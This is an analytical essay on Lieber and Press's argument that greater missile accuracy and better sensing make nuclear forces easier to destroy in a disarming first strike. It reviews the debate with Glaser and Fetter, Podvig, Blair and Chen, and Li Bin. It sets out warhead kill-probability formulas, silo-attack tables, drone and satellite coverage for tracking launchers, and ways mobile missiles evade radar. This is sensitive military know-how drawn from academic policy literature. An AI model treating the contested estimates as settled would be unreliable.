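# Lieber and Press's "New Era of Counterforce": accuracy, sensing and the survival of nuclear forces

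## The argument and why survivability matters

In "The New Era of Counterforce," published in the journal *International Security* in spring 2017, the American political scientists Keir Lieber of Georgetown University and Daryl Press of Dartmouth College argue that nuclear weapons are becoming easier to destroy before their owner can fire them. Counterforce means attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. For most of the nuclear age, analysts thought that a disarming strike, a first strike meant to destroy all or nearly all of those forces, would fail against any large arsenal. Lieber and Press think the computer revolution has changed this. Missiles now land close enough to destroy weapons in reinforced shelters, and sensors are getting better at finding hidden weapons.

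Lieber and Press argue that some arsenals are more exposed than others. A rich state can still keep its forces safe, at considerable cost, but a poorer one that faces a technologically advanced enemy will struggle. They use their calculations to show the trend, not to assess any particular arsenal. The article broadens an argument they first made in 2006, that the United States might soon be able to disarm Russia or China.

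### Deterrence by retaliation

Nuclear deterrence works through the threat of retaliation. A country can retaliate only with the weapons that survive an attack, which make up its retaliatory force. Survivability is the ability of a nuclear force to withstand a first strike and still retaliate.

Nuclear weapons suit this purpose unusually well, as Press explains in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023). They are small enough to hide. Each one does so much damage that an attacker who fails to destroy a few may face a catastrophe, and missile defences let some warheads through.

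Strategists disagree about how certain retaliation has to be. Optimists, as Press calls them, think the mere possibility of retaliation will deter almost anyone. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote that ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history". Pessimists think retaliation should be assured, because deterrence has to hold against the most aggressive leader on the worst day of a losing war. Press observes that nearly all nuclear-armed states have sided with the pessimists when planning their own forces. China was the exception for years but has now moved toward assured retaliation.

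Much of the 2017 argument depends on this disagreement. If a one-in-ten chance of losing a city is enough to deter, a fall in the certainty of retaliation from 99 percent to 80 percent changes little. History gives the optimists some support, though the cases are few. Ludvik (2017), reviewing the article in *Article Review 88*, points out that the arsenals of small nuclear powers have always been of doubtful survivability, and that stronger enemies considered disarming attacks on them but never carried one out. But he credits several things besides the fear of retaliation, including conventional deterrence, alliances and geography.

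### Three ways to protect a force

Lieber and Press sort the methods of protection into hardening, concealment and redundancy.

Hardening means placing weapons in reinforced structures, such as underground silos for missiles and shelters for aircraft. This sacrifices secrecy, because the construction is hard to hide and a silo cannot be moved after an enemy finds it. According to Lieber and Press, Chinese planners assume that the United States has already located their underground nuclear sites.

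Concealment protects weapons by hiding or moving them. Missile submarines, which are nuclear-powered and carry nuclear ballistic missiles, do this at sea. Mobile launchers, the vehicles that carry, raise and fire a missile, do it on land. Relying on concealment means giving up armour, so an enemy that finds a launcher or submarine can usually destroy it easily.

Lieber and Press also describe concealment as "fail deadly". A hidden force may go from highly survivable to completely vulnerable almost overnight once the enemy works out how to find it, and the enemy has every reason to keep the discovery secret. A silo, by contrast, becomes less safe gradually as enemy missiles improve, and its owner can roughly follow the decline. During parts of the Cold War, for example, the US Navy trailed Soviet missile submarines on patrol, and for several years Soviet leaders did not know how exposed those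 submarines were. After they found out, they needed more than a decade to develop good countermeasures.

Some states try to combine the two methods. China appears to plan to move its mobile missiles from their garrisons to remote protective sites in a crisis. This brings some of the benefits of both methods but also some of the drawbacks, since the missiles are exposed on the road and at any site the enemy has already identified.

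Redundancy means having more than one of everything: more weapons, several types of missile and aircraft, spare bases and communication lines. It costs money, and Lieber and Press add that it can lead to complacency. They say little else about it, except that the world's stockpiles have shrunk by about 80 percent since the end of the Cold War. Ludvik also remarks on how little they say. This gap matters because redundancy is the only protection that a government can rebuild without having to evade anyone's sensors. China seems to be doing so. In 2022, as Avey notes in *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), the US Defense Department projected a Chinese stockpile of about 1,500 warheads by 2035.

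### Why a disarming strike must be almost perfect

Suppose a state has *n* weapons and an attacker destroys each with probability *p*, independently of the others. On average *n*(1 − *p*) weapons survive, and the chance that none survives is *pⁿ*. With 100 weapons and *p* = 0.95, which would be a superb result in most kinds of warfare, five weapons survive on average and the chance that none survives is about 0.6 percent. Even with *p* = 0.99, that chance is only about 37 percent.

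| Weapons attacked | Chance of destroying each | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 300 | 0.99 | 3 | 5% |

Having many weapons therefore protects a force even when each one is highly vulnerable, and small arsenals have less of this protection. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter considered China's arsenal in "Should the United States Reject MAD?" (2016), an article on mutual assured destruction (MAD) and American nuclear strategy toward China. China then had about 20 silo-based missiles that could reach the United States. Glaser and Fetter estimated that if American intelligence had located every silo, a first strike would have a 55 to 95 percent chance of destroying all the missiles. Under the simple model above, that corresponds to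 a chance of roughly 97 to 99.7 percent of destroying each silo.

Some missiles that survive the attack would fail or be intercepted before reaching a city. Glaser and Fetter assume that 80 percent of surviving missiles launch properly, and that two American interceptors meet each incoming warhead, each with a 30 percent chance of stopping it. A surviving weapon then has about a 39 percent chance of getting through. For the force of 100 attacked at *p* = 0.95, the chance that no weapon gets through rises from 0.6 percent to about 14 percent. If decoys and attacks on radars defeat the interceptors, as Glaser and Fetter expect they would, that chance falls below 2 percent.

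The result depends more on the assumption of independence than on any of these figures. Suppose there is an even chance that the attacker has discovered a flaw common to the whole force, such as a way to track every submarine of one class. With the flaw, *p* is 0.999, and without it, 0.90. The average number of survivors is still about five, but the chance that none survives rises to about 45 percent. An attacker who knows it has found the flaw has a 90 percent chance of destroying the whole force, while the owner still expects five survivors. This is the arithmetic behind "fail deadly", and a reason not to take too much comfort from the 0.6 percent figure, which assumes independence.

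### The theory of the nuclear revolution

Lieber and Press also challenge the theory of the nuclear revolution, which took shape late in the Cold War. Its leading proponents were the political scientists Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz. The theory starts from the idea that when each of two rivals can devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike, neither can win a war between them. Scholars call this condition stalemate.

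If states have secure retaliatory forces, arms races between them should end. Jervis reasoned that a state with such a force need not respond when its rival builds more weapons, because the extra weapons do not threaten its security. Territory should also matter less, since a state no longer needs buffer zones to keep out an invader, and Waltz wrote that nuclear weapons "make alliances obsolete". War between nuclear powers should be very unlikely.

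As the theory predicted, the United States and the Soviet Union avoided a major war, but the rest of the prediction held up poorly. The two countries kept up an arms race for decades, courted allies and competed for influence in distant countries, even though their arsenals seemed safe from a disarming strike. Proponents of the theory blamed misguided leaders, dysfunctional bureaucracies and domestic politics. Jervis, for example, titled one of his books *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy*.

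Lieber and Press offer a simpler explanation, that rivalry persists because stalemate can be reversed. If a state's arsenal is secure today but may be vulnerable in twenty years, the state has good reason to keep spending on it. It also has reason to worry about a rival's economic growth, which pays for the rival's research, and to value allies for the money and territory they contribute. It may even hope to break the stalemate in its own favour. Lieber and Press agree with the theory's proponents that secure arsenals would bring security. They reject the proponents' further claim, as Avey sets it out, that mutual vulnerability is almost impossible to undo once reached.

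The persistence of rivalry does not show whether stalemate really was fragile, though, because leaders who wrongly believed it was would have behaved much the same as leaders who were right. Evidence that the balance actually shifted would help, and the best that Lieber and Press have is the trailing of Soviet submarines. It shows that one supposedly invulnerable part of an arsenal was vulnerable for years, but not that the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union, which also had a very large force of missiles on land. Glaser and Fetter hold that Washington kept investing heavily in the means to attack Soviet nuclear forces long after it had any realistic prospect of meaningfully limiting the damage from Soviet retaliation.

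Lieber and Press expanded the argument in their 2020 book, *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*. Its third chapter, "Escaping Stalemate", is a revised version of the article. They write in the acknowledgments that they had framed the book much more narrowly until colleagues at a workshop in Chicago persuaded them that it was a critique of the whole theory of the nuclear revolution. They argue that stalemate is hard to reach and keep, and that even states that achieve it still face problems of deterrence. Avey, who reviewed the book alongside three others, accepts much of this but argues that some nuclear states face less pressure to compete than others, and that the older theory may still describe behaviour well where the pressure is modest. He also notes that the theory's critics concede that major war between nuclear powers is unlikely.

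### Arms cuts and restraint

Two policy conclusions in the article go against usual arms control practice. One is that further cuts to nuclear arsenals may be dangerous. Press later explained that during the Cold War, only nuclear weapons could destroy hardened nuclear sites, so equal cuts on both sides reduced both the targets and the weapons that could attack them. Nuclear treaties do not count conventional weapons that can destroy the same sites, so cuts can now reduce the targets without reducing these weapons.

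If two states each have 200 single-warhead missiles, all in silos, and destroying a silo takes two shots, an attacker needs 400 shots but has only 200. Adding 100 suitable conventional missiles gives it 300, which is still too few. If both sides then cut to 100 nuclear missiles, the attacker needs only 200 shots, exactly the number it now has. The example is artificial, but it shows how an equal cut can leave both sides less safe. It is more an argument against counting only nuclear weapons than against cuts themselves. Lieber and Press doubt that a treaty covering more than nuclear weapons is practical, since accurate missiles and good sensors are now central to conventional warfare.

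They also conclude from this that restraint in counterforce may gain little. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, an International Security policy brief that accompanied the article, they write that the United States will keep improving its sensors and precision weapons whether or not it wants to threaten anyone's nuclear arsenal, so rivals will feel threatened either way. The capability could also be useful. In an essay for Gavin, Acton and colleagues' *Policy Roundtable 1-4 (2016) on U.S. Nuclear Policy*, they describe a weaker country that is losing a conventional war and uses nuclear weapons to force a halt. North Korea is their main example. The ability to disarm such a country might discourage it from escalating, and would limit the harm if it escalated anyway. They acknowledge the risks, including arms races and an incentive for a frightened opponent to strike first, and in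 the 2017 article they say that whether the benefits outweigh the dangers depends on the case.

Their later writing treats larger arsenals as less inevitable. Press holds that a state can build a robust deterrent from a mix of mobile and hardened forces without a major expansion. In *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023), a paper on the growth of China's arsenal, Lieber and Press suggest that Washington might avoid a costly new arms competition by rethinking its planning principles, including its prohibition on deliberately targeting civilians. Targeting civilians raises an obvious moral objection, but an arsenal that threatens cities does not have to grow whenever the other side digs more silos, as one aimed at silos does.

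Glaser and Fetter made the opposite case about counterforce a year before the 2017 article. They distinguish deterrence from damage limitation, which is the ability to meaningfully reduce the harm an enemy could do in an all-out nuclear war. A leader who would be deterred from starting a war by the loss of one city might still prefer losing ten cities to losing a hundred once convinced that the enemy was about to launch. They therefore see some sense in damage limitation, but they think the United States should give up seeking it against China.

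Part of the reason is feasibility. Besides its silos, China had about 25 mobile missiles able to reach the United States, and Glaser and Fetter judged that these would probably survive an American strike. On their assumptions about reliability, 20 would launch and at least 10 warheads would arrive. They also cited estimates by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, of how many Chinese warheads would survive an American strike if China's forces were at low alert. The number rose from 6 in 2003 to between 15 and 27 in 2017. This counts against any general claim that nuclear forces are becoming more vulnerable, since American accuracy and sensors were improving throughout those years.

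Glaser and Fetter call the pursuit "a doubly bad bet". Their larger reason is that success would bring little benefit. American and allied conventional forces can already deter a major attack on Japan, so an extra nuclear threat would add almost nothing. The effort to acquire it would also sour relations with China and push both sides toward early escalation in a crisis.

Each side's argument rests on assumptions that the other can dispute. Glaser and Fetter's argument depends on China dispersing its missiles early in a crisis, operating them well in the field, and keeping the ability to order a launch after an attack on its command system. They admit that the Soviet Union failed to operate its forces as survivability required, despite strong incentives to protect them. Their argument also depends on the conventional balance in East Asia holding, except over Taiwan, where the balance had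 already shifted toward China. In that case, they judge that American interests are too limited to justify the added risk.

Lieber and Press's argument depends on the assumption that restraint achieves nothing, which is the weaker assumption. General progress in accuracy and sensing may well be unstoppable, but the additions that Glaser and Fetter expect to alarm Beijing most are particular programmes, such as satellites for tracking Chinese mobile missiles and a national missile defence built to stop Chinese warheads. The United States could decline to build those and still modernise its conventional forces.

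## Hitting targets whose position is known

Silos, airfields and submarine piers cannot move, so an attacker that has found one needs only to land enough warheads close enough to destroy it. The argument Lieber and Press made in two 2006 articles was mainly about such targets. Their 2017 article repeated the calculation with newer weapons.

### The claim of nuclear primacy

In *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2006), Lieber and Press wrote that the United States was close to "nuclear primacy", the ability to destroy a rival's long-range nuclear arsenal in a first strike. They thought it could already do this to China and would probably soon be able to do it to Russia. *The End of MAD?* (*International Security*, 2006), the longer version, forecast that the balance would keep shifting in America's favour.

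The case rested partly on improvements in American weapons and partly on the state of the Russian and Chinese arsenals. Russia had 58 percent fewer intercontinental missiles and 80 percent fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union had in its last days. Its submarines made about two patrols a year, down from 60 in 1990, and its mobile missiles rarely left their bases. China's entire intercontinental force was 18 single-warhead missiles, kept unfuelled with their warheads in storage.

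To test the claim against Russia, the harder case, Lieber and Press ran an exchange model, which assigns weapons to targets, calculates each weapon's chance of destroying its target from its accuracy, power and reliability, and counts what is left. In the model, they aimed 2,890 nuclear weapons at 799 Russian targets. The attack had a good chance of destroying every bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. This result held if American weapons were 20 percent less accurate than expected, or only 70 percent reliable, or if Russian silos were 50 percent harder. They reported these changes separately, not in combination.

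Lieber and Press made two other assumptions that mattered more, that the attack would surprise Russia at its normal peacetime alert and that Russia could not fire before the first warheads landed. They were open about the first, writing that a strike on an alerted Russian arsenal "would still likely fail". They expected a strike on China to succeed whether or not its arsenal was on alert.

### The rebuttals

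Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, disputed the claim that those forces were decaying, first on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006), and then in a letter to *Foreign Affairs*, *Open to question* (2006). He pointed out that the American force had shrunk by similar proportions since the Cold War, so cuts alone did not show deterioration. Lieber and Press had written that failed tests were delaying Russia's new missiles, but the Topol-M had failed only one of 15 flight tests. Mobile missiles would soon make up about half of Russia's land-based force. Outsiders knew very little about how often these missiles went on patrol, and Podvig thought it "a stretch to assume" that they never did.

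Lieber and Press replied in the comments under Podvig's post. They said they had relied on interviews with a few experts and had claimed only that the whole mobile force was at times in its garrisons. They also noted that Podvig had made much the same assumption in a draft article.

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, and the editor Chen Yali had different information. In *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy* (2006), they cited experts with access to intelligence who said that at least one regiment of nine mobile missiles, and often two, was typically in the field. Blair and Chen concluded that between a handful and tens of Russia's mobile weapons, on land and at sea, would survive. Both sides relied on private conversations, so the public record does not settle who was right. The whole claim depends on the answer, because nine surviving missiles are enough to destroy several cities.

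The assumption of surprise is harder to defend. Blair and Chen pointed out that American bombers normally stand unarmed. Preparing the first of them would take at least 12 hours, and preparing most of the force would take about three days, all visible to Russian intelligence. James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School argued in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (2007), a set of letters to *International Security*, that the United States might have the opportunity to disarm Russia in peacetime but would have no reason to try. It might have a reason in a crisis, but by then Russia would probably have sent some submarines to sea and moved some missiles out of garrison.

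In reply to Wirtz, Lieber and Press said that great powers do not usually leave their forces open to surprise attack, least of all Russia, which suffered one in 1941. They also thought that dispersal might not protect Russia for much longer as its crews lost practice and American tracking improved. Neither point makes a surprise attack on Russia plausible, and they had already agreed in the exchange with Podvig that it was not. They said they had modelled Russia because it was the hardest case, and that their concern was how Russia and China would respond to being vulnerable. This is a more modest claim than most readers took from the *Foreign Affairs* article.

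The Pentagon objected mainly to Lieber and Press's claim that Washington was deliberately seeking primacy. Their evidence included a new fuse that would make most submarine warheads useful against silos. In *Nuclear Exchange* (2006), a set of letters to *Foreign Affairs*, Peter Flory, an assistant secretary of defense, wrote that their essay contained so many errors that the department had to respond. As Blair and Chen summarise the exchange, Flory argued that deep cuts in the arsenal did not fit a first-strike strategy. Keith Payne, a former defence official, added that by the mid-1960s Washington had given up the idea of winning a nuclear war. Lieber and Press replied that the smaller force was deadlier than deterrence required, and that declassified documents showed planning for pre-emptive attack as late as 1969.

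Blair and Chen thought both sides had missed the best evidence. American planners had orders to be able to destroy 70 to 90 percent of Soviet targets, which sometimes meant aiming dozens of warheads at one site, such as the 69 assigned to a radar near Moscow in 1991. The required level of destruction was aggressive, but a true first-strike policy would have aimed for 100 percent. Podvig also doubted that primacy was deliberate policy, but wrote on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces that being unintended did not make the capability any less real or dangerous. That seems right, since a Russian planner has to worry about what the weapons can do.

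Other critics questioned the value of primacy. In the *International Security* letters, Tom Sauer argued that one accurate and invulnerable weapon is enough to deter, and Jeffrey Lantis argued that American superiority had won few concessions. Lieber and Press replied by citing the gambles that governments took in the two world wars, and the Berlin and Cuban crises, in which they think nuclear superiority helped Washington. Blair and Chen offered a better test because, by their account, Russia's forces had been just as vulnerable since the early 1990s and the predicted arms race and crises had not followed. But those years were unusually friendly, so we can infer little from them about how a vulnerable Russia would behave in a confrontation.

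### Moscow's reaction and the forecast

The Christian Science Monitor's *In Moscow, buzz over arms race II* described a "very nervous" response in Russian security circles in April 2006. President Vladimir Putin promised to spend more on weapons. Alexei Arbatov, an arms control expert, wanted Topol-M production raised from eight missiles a year to about 30. Russian technical experts mostly rejected the analysis (Safranchuk 2006, *Beyond MAD*), and some commentators suspected that the article was a deliberate provocation. Former prime minister Yegor Gaidar complained that it would undermine pro-Western liberals in Russia.

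The forecast that the American advantage would grow has held up badly, most clearly for China. Lieber and Press gave China only a slim chance of having a survivable deterrent within ten years. By 2016 China had the mobile missiles that Glaser and Fetter expected to survive an American strike. In 2023 Lieber and Press wrote of "emerging tripolarity", with China as a third major nuclear power, and they later wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that China was doubling its arsenal. Russia also brought new missiles and submarines into service.

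Lieber and Press forecast that American primacy would last unless Washington changed course or Moscow and Beijing expanded their forces and raised their readiness. They also predicted that China would react more vigorously than Russia. They were right about the direction of China's response, whatever its causes, but wrong about how long it would take.

### The silo calculation

The 2017 article starts from a narrower question: how likely is one warhead to destroy one silo? Two distances matter. The circular error probable (CEP) is the median miss distance, so half of the warheads fired land within it. The lethal radius is the distance within which a detonation destroys the target. If *R* is the chance that the missile and warhead work at all, the chance of destroying the target is

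*P* = *R* × (1 − 0.5^((lethal radius/CEP)²))

When the CEP equals the lethal radius, half of the working warheads destroy the target. If the CEP is half the lethal radius, one in sixteen misses. Accuracy matters more than explosive power because doubling the lethal radius takes a warhead roughly eight times as powerful.

Lieber and Press apply this to the Minuteman III, the American land-based missile, attacking a silo built to withstand a blast pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch. Better guidance reportedly cut its CEP from 183 metres to 120. A lethal radius of about 233 metres, worked back from their published results, and a reliability of 80 percent give:

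- in 1985, 0.8 × (1 − 0.5^((233/183)²)) = 0.54
- in 2017, 0.8 × (1 − 0.5^((233/120)²)) = 0.74

These figures match the 54 and 74 percent in the article. Submarine-launched missiles improved more. In 1985, one of their warheads had a 9 percent chance of destroying such a silo. By 2017, a W88, the more powerful of the Trident II missile's two warhead types, had an 80 percent chance.

Even 80 percent is far too low for a disarming strike, so an attacker has to send several warheads at each silo. For decades, planners gained little from sending more than two because of fratricide. One warhead's explosion can destroy or deflect the next, and a burst near the ground raises dust that can wreck later arrivals for about 20 minutes. Lieber and Press argue that accuracy has largely removed the problem. A missile that breaks down usually never explodes near the target, and one that hits destroys the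 silo, so later warheads aren't needed. Fratricide therefore matters mainly when a warhead arrives and misses. By the formula, such misses fall from 26 percent of Minuteman shots in 1985 to 6 percent in 2017.

Two other improvements help the attacker. With rapid retargeting, crews who see a missile fail early in flight can assign its target to a reserve missile. Lieber and Press do not know whether American war plans make full use of this. A compensating fuse corrects part of a warhead's error by changing the height at which it explodes. If the warhead is about to fly past the target, for instance, the fuse sets it off earlier. Drawing on work by the physicist Theodore Postol, Lieber and Press estimate that the fuse closes about half the gap between the W88 and the weaker but more numerous W76. In 2016 the United States reportedly had 384 W88s and 768 W76s, so the fuse roughly tripled the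 number of submarine warheads useful against silos.

They then add these improvements together in an attack on 200 silos, about the size of Russia's silo force. In 1985 two warheads per silo would have left 42 standing. In the best 2017 cases, which assume 90 percent reliability and either retargeting or a third warhead for each silo, none is expected to survive. Two W76s per silo with the new fuse leave one. The formula gives similar figures, and also the chance that the attack destroys every silo:

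| Attack on 200 silos | Chance per warhead | Average silos left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III, 1985, two warheads each | 54% | 42 | practically zero |
| Minuteman III, 2017, two warheads each | 74% | 13 | practically zero |
| Trident II/W88, two warheads each | 80% | 8 | under 0.1% |
| Trident II/W88 at 90% reliability, two each | 90% | 2 | 13% |
| Trident II/W88 at 90% reliability, three each | 90% | 0.2 | 82% |

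An expectation of no survivors therefore doesn't rule them out. Even in the last row, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one silo survives. The attack would also take 600 W88s, far more than the United States had. Lieber and Press say that a mixture of W88s and W76s could carry it out, so their argument that a force of this size could be destroyed depends on the new fuse.

Reliability also explains two figures that seem to conflict with the article. In the International Security policy brief, Lieber and Press give a single submarine warhead about a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo, compared with 80 percent in the article. The brief probably assumes 90 percent reliability, which they think is more realistic for modern missiles. In 2023 Press put the chance for two warheads at 96 percent. That matches two warheads with an 80 percent chance each, while two with the Minuteman's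 74 percent chance would give 93 percent.

### Low-fallout strikes

Lieber and Press consider it just as important that greater accuracy can reduce fallout. To destroy a silo with a powerful warhead, an attacker has to explode it near the ground, where the fireball sucks up debris and spreads it as radioactive fallout. A much weaker weapon can destroy the same silo while exploding high enough to avoid most of this fallout, but only if it is very accurate. Fear of killing millions of civilians, some of them in allied countries, has been a reason not to attempt a disarming strike, but Lieber and Press think that reason is weakening.

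Lieber and Press use Defense Department fallout software to compare two attacks on five imaginary hardened sites around the edge of North Korea. One uses ten W88 warheads, each with the power of 455,000 tons of TNT, exploding at ground level, and the other uses twenty guided bombs, each with the power of 300 tons of TNT, exploding in the air. Both attacks have a better than 95 percent chance of destroying each site. The first kills millions of people across the Korean peninsula, while the second causes deaths comparable to those from a conventional operation, provided that the sites are outside cities.

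Lieber and Press warn against taking the exact results seriously, since winds change, but say the contrast holds regardless of wind direction. That is probably true of five remote sites. Elsewhere in the article, though, they suggest a disarming attack on North Korea could plausibly involve 100 targets. Some of those might be in or near cities, and Lieber and Press accept that a government could put them there on purpose.

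Unlike the missile strikes in the table, the low-fallout attack relies on bombs carried by aircraft, which take longer than missiles to reach their targets and are exposed to air defences. A low-yield missile warhead would need a CEP of about 50 metres. By public estimates no intercontinental missile had achieved that in 2017, although Lieber and Press think compensating fuses might make up for the lower accuracy. They had therefore shown that an attack could be fast or low in fallout, but not clearly that it could be both. An attack on a large arsenal would still cause enormous casualties. In his 2007 letter, Wirtz drew on an older study to suggest that the attack on Russia modelled in 2006 would kill or injure about 25 million people.

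### What the calculation leaves out

Lieber and Press argue convincingly for the trend they describe, but it is easier to show that trend than to show that a disarming strike would achieve the near-perfect result it needs.

The true accuracy of American missiles is secret, and Blair and Chen found that public estimates differed by 30 percent or more. Missiles may also do worse in war than in tests. If the Minuteman's CEP were 50 percent larger than the article assumes, it would be 180 metres, almost exactly the 1985 figure, and the two-warhead attack would leave about 41 silos instead of 13. Lower accuracy would matter less for the W88, because almost all of its failures in the model come from breakdowns.

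A fault that all the warheads share would do more damage to the attacker's plan. The formula, like the earlier survivor arithmetic, assumes that warheads fail independently, which is why a third warhead cuts the expected survivors from two to 0.2. But if 90 percent reliability means a one-in-ten chance that a whole class of warheads does not work, a second or third warhead of the same type adds nothing, and the attacker faces a one-in-ten chance of complete failure. Using different types against each silo reduces this risk, but some remains because no government can test the whole operation in advance.

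The model also assumes that the attacker knows where every weapon is. Accuracy doesn't help against a silo the attacker hasn't found, and warheads aimed at decoys are wasted. In 2006 Lieber and Press doubted that decoys could protect China's nuclear force, because China would have needed nearly a thousand to make an attack on it as difficult as one on Russia.

The most direct answer to accurate missiles is to launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack so that the incoming warheads hit empty silos. According to Blair and Chen, both superpowers had come to prefer this option by the 1980s. It worked best against land-based missiles, which take 25 to 30 minutes to arrive. Submarine missiles can arrive in about 15 minutes or less, and once the United States had Trident missiles able to destroy silos, Russia could no longer count on firing in time. But Blair and Chen estimate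 that the American warheads would arrive only seconds to a few minutes before Russia could launch, a margin too small for any cautious planner to rely on. The zero in the 2017 calculation therefore assumes that the attacker's warheads arrive just before the defender can launch.

Launch on warning is risky because leaders have only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. In *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch* (2006), Podvig argued that upgrading Russia's warning system was more likely to increase the chance of an accident than to reduce it, presumably because leaders who trust their sensors are readier to act on them. He proposed that both countries keep their entire forces at low readiness without revealing their actual alert status, so that an attacker would be unsure which missiles could fire. But missiles that were actually at low readiness could not launch on warning, so those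 in silos would have to survive the attack in place.

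## Finding mobile launchers and submarines

An attacker can aim at a silo years in advance, but to destroy a mobile launcher or a submarine, it must find the target and track it until a weapon arrives. Lieber and Press call this the biggest remaining obstacle to a disarming strike, but they argue that it is shrinking.

Lieber and Press point to five trends in sensing since the early Cold War. Sensors now sit on more kinds of platform, including drones, unattended devices on the ground or seabed, and spyware in an enemy's computers. They collect more kinds of signal, from radar echoes to vapours leaking from a distant factory. They can observe one place for months, whereas a spy plane could only take snapshots. They also show finer detail. The first American spy satellite, Corona, could show objects 25 feet across, and by 2017 commercial satellites could show objects one foot across. Finally,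 the data arrive sooner. Early satellites dropped canisters of film, which could take weeks to reach an analyst, while modern ones transmit almost immediately. Continuous observation matters most for finding mobile launchers, because occasional photographs are enough to count them but not to follow them.

### The North Korean test case

To show the combined effect of these trends, Lieber and Press model an American-led hunt for North Korea's mobile launchers. They assume the launchers stay in hardened shelters in peacetime and some disperse during a conflict. Before a war, intelligence staff would map the missile units' garrisons, patrol routes and habits. Once war began, some sensors would scan wide areas for possible targets, and others would provide enough detail to identify them.

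Radar satellites would do much of the scanning. They use synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which uses the satellite's motion to make detailed images, even at night and through cloud. SAR long had trouble with moving vehicles, but newer processing can detect them. According to Lieber and Press, a civilian satellite can scan a strip 150 kilometres wide and detect a moving lorry in it. A strip centred on a missile garrison would cover every road within two hours' drive. The evidence for the width is indirect because the published test tracked ships, but one of its authors told Lieber and Press that the method should also work for lorries.

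North Korea's mountains hide some of its roads from satellites. A satellite passing within 1,500 kilometres to the side of the peninsula can see 90 percent of the country's roads on average, and each satellite makes about 2.5 such passes a day. The six American satellites that Lieber and Press list would together make about 15 passes a day, or one every 96 minutes on average. If Germany, Italy, Japan and Israel shared data from another 14 satellites, the gap between passes could fall to 24 minutes.

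Drones would fill some of the gaps. Lieber and Press place four large surveillance drones 80 kilometres outside North Korea, beyond the reach of most of its air defences, and four stealthy drones inside the country.

| Sensors | Roads visible | When |
|---|---|---|
| Radar satellite | 90% on average | during each pass |
| Four drones outside North Korea | 54% | continuously |
| Four stealthy drones inside it | 84% | within five minutes of an alert |
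| All eight drones | 97% | partly continuously, partly after an alert |

Only 54 percent of the roads are under continuous watch. The rest of the 97 percent are roads that a stealthy drone could inspect in time if another sensor had already noticed a vehicle there. Lieber and Press limit these drones to inspection because searching for targets would mean flying high and perhaps using powerful radar, which would expose them to air defences. Away from the coast, the first alert would therefore have to come from satellites, which are overhead only some of the time, or from ground sensors, which someone would first have to plant. Keeping four drones in position would require at least 12 aircraft, not counting losses.

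Lieber and Press warn against applying these results directly to Russia or China, which are larger and have bigger arsenals and better air defences. They think sensors are making those arsenals more vulnerable too, but more slowly.

### Following a whole force

An attacker also has to follow every launcher, not just see the roads they use. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021), a research proposal with tentative findings, raises this objection to Lieber and Press. An attacker wants to destroy all the launchers at nearly the same moment. Some will be hidden when it decides to strike, so it must have tracked the whole force for days or weeks beforehand, in all weather.

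Regular gaps in satellite coverage make this very hard, because orbits are predictable and a crew can stay under cover during each pass and drive between passes. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher can move 16 kilometres in a 24-minute gap. After it hides again, the attacker no longer knows where it is, and every further gap widens the area it could be in. Lieber and Press anticipate this objection and argue that crews would need precise information about orbits and would have little margin for error. That is a real difficulty for North Korea, but probably a smaller one for Russia or China.

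Even a small chance of losing track of a launcher adds up quickly. Suppose the attacker has a 99.9 percent chance of keeping track of a launcher through any one gap. With a gap every 24 minutes, there are 60 a day, so the chance of still tracking one launcher after a day is about 94 percent. The chance of still tracking all 20 launchers in a small force is about 30 percent. This understates the attacker's chances in one respect, because an attacker can find a lost launcher again. But the launcher does not need to move, and radar that detects only moving vehicles cannot detect it while it is parked.

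An attacker relying on satellites needs radar because darkness and cloud often block ordinary imaging satellites. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that these satellites can see the ground for only about 30 percent of all hours over land. They checked hourly weather for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that all four were visible at the same time for less than 1 percent of the year.

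### Hiding from radar

In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li Bin, an arms control specialist at Tsinghua University, examined a proposed American system of 21 radar satellites. The satellites would have carried moving-target radar, which detects moving vehicles by the Doppler shift of their echoes. Li assumed that China's DF-31 missile would travel on ordinary roads at 20 kilometres an hour, and found several ways it could avoid detection.

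Lieber and Press allow for mountains blocking the radar's view, while Li examined the effect of buildings and trees beside the road. A row of three-storey buildings three metres from the launcher hides it from any satellite lower than about 51 degrees above the horizon. The radar also can't detect a launcher almost directly beneath the satellite, from about 70 degrees upwards. The launcher is therefore detectable only when the satellite is between these two angles, and Li put the chance of detection on such a road at less than one in four. Trees with broad crowns on both sides reduce that chance almost to zero.

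A launcher can also evade the radar by turning. The Doppler shift depends on how fast the vehicle moves toward or away from the satellite, so a launcher driving at right angles to the radar beam disappears from view. On a straight road, it stays hidden for about 30 to 90 seconds. If it disappears at a busy junction, the radar may not be able to tell which reappearing vehicle is the launcher.

The third method is to reduce the echo. Li proposed covering the launcher with a flat-sided box whose walls tilt so that they don't reflect radar back to the satellite. A weaker echo shortens the radar's range, so the system needs more satellites to cover the same ground. If the box cut the launcher's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar, from 10 square metres to 2, the number of satellites needed would rise from 21 to 50. At 0.2 square metres it would be 200. The figures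 are theoretical and the design is untested, and Li admitted that the front of the lorry would be hard to shield, but even a modest reduction would be expensive for the attacker.

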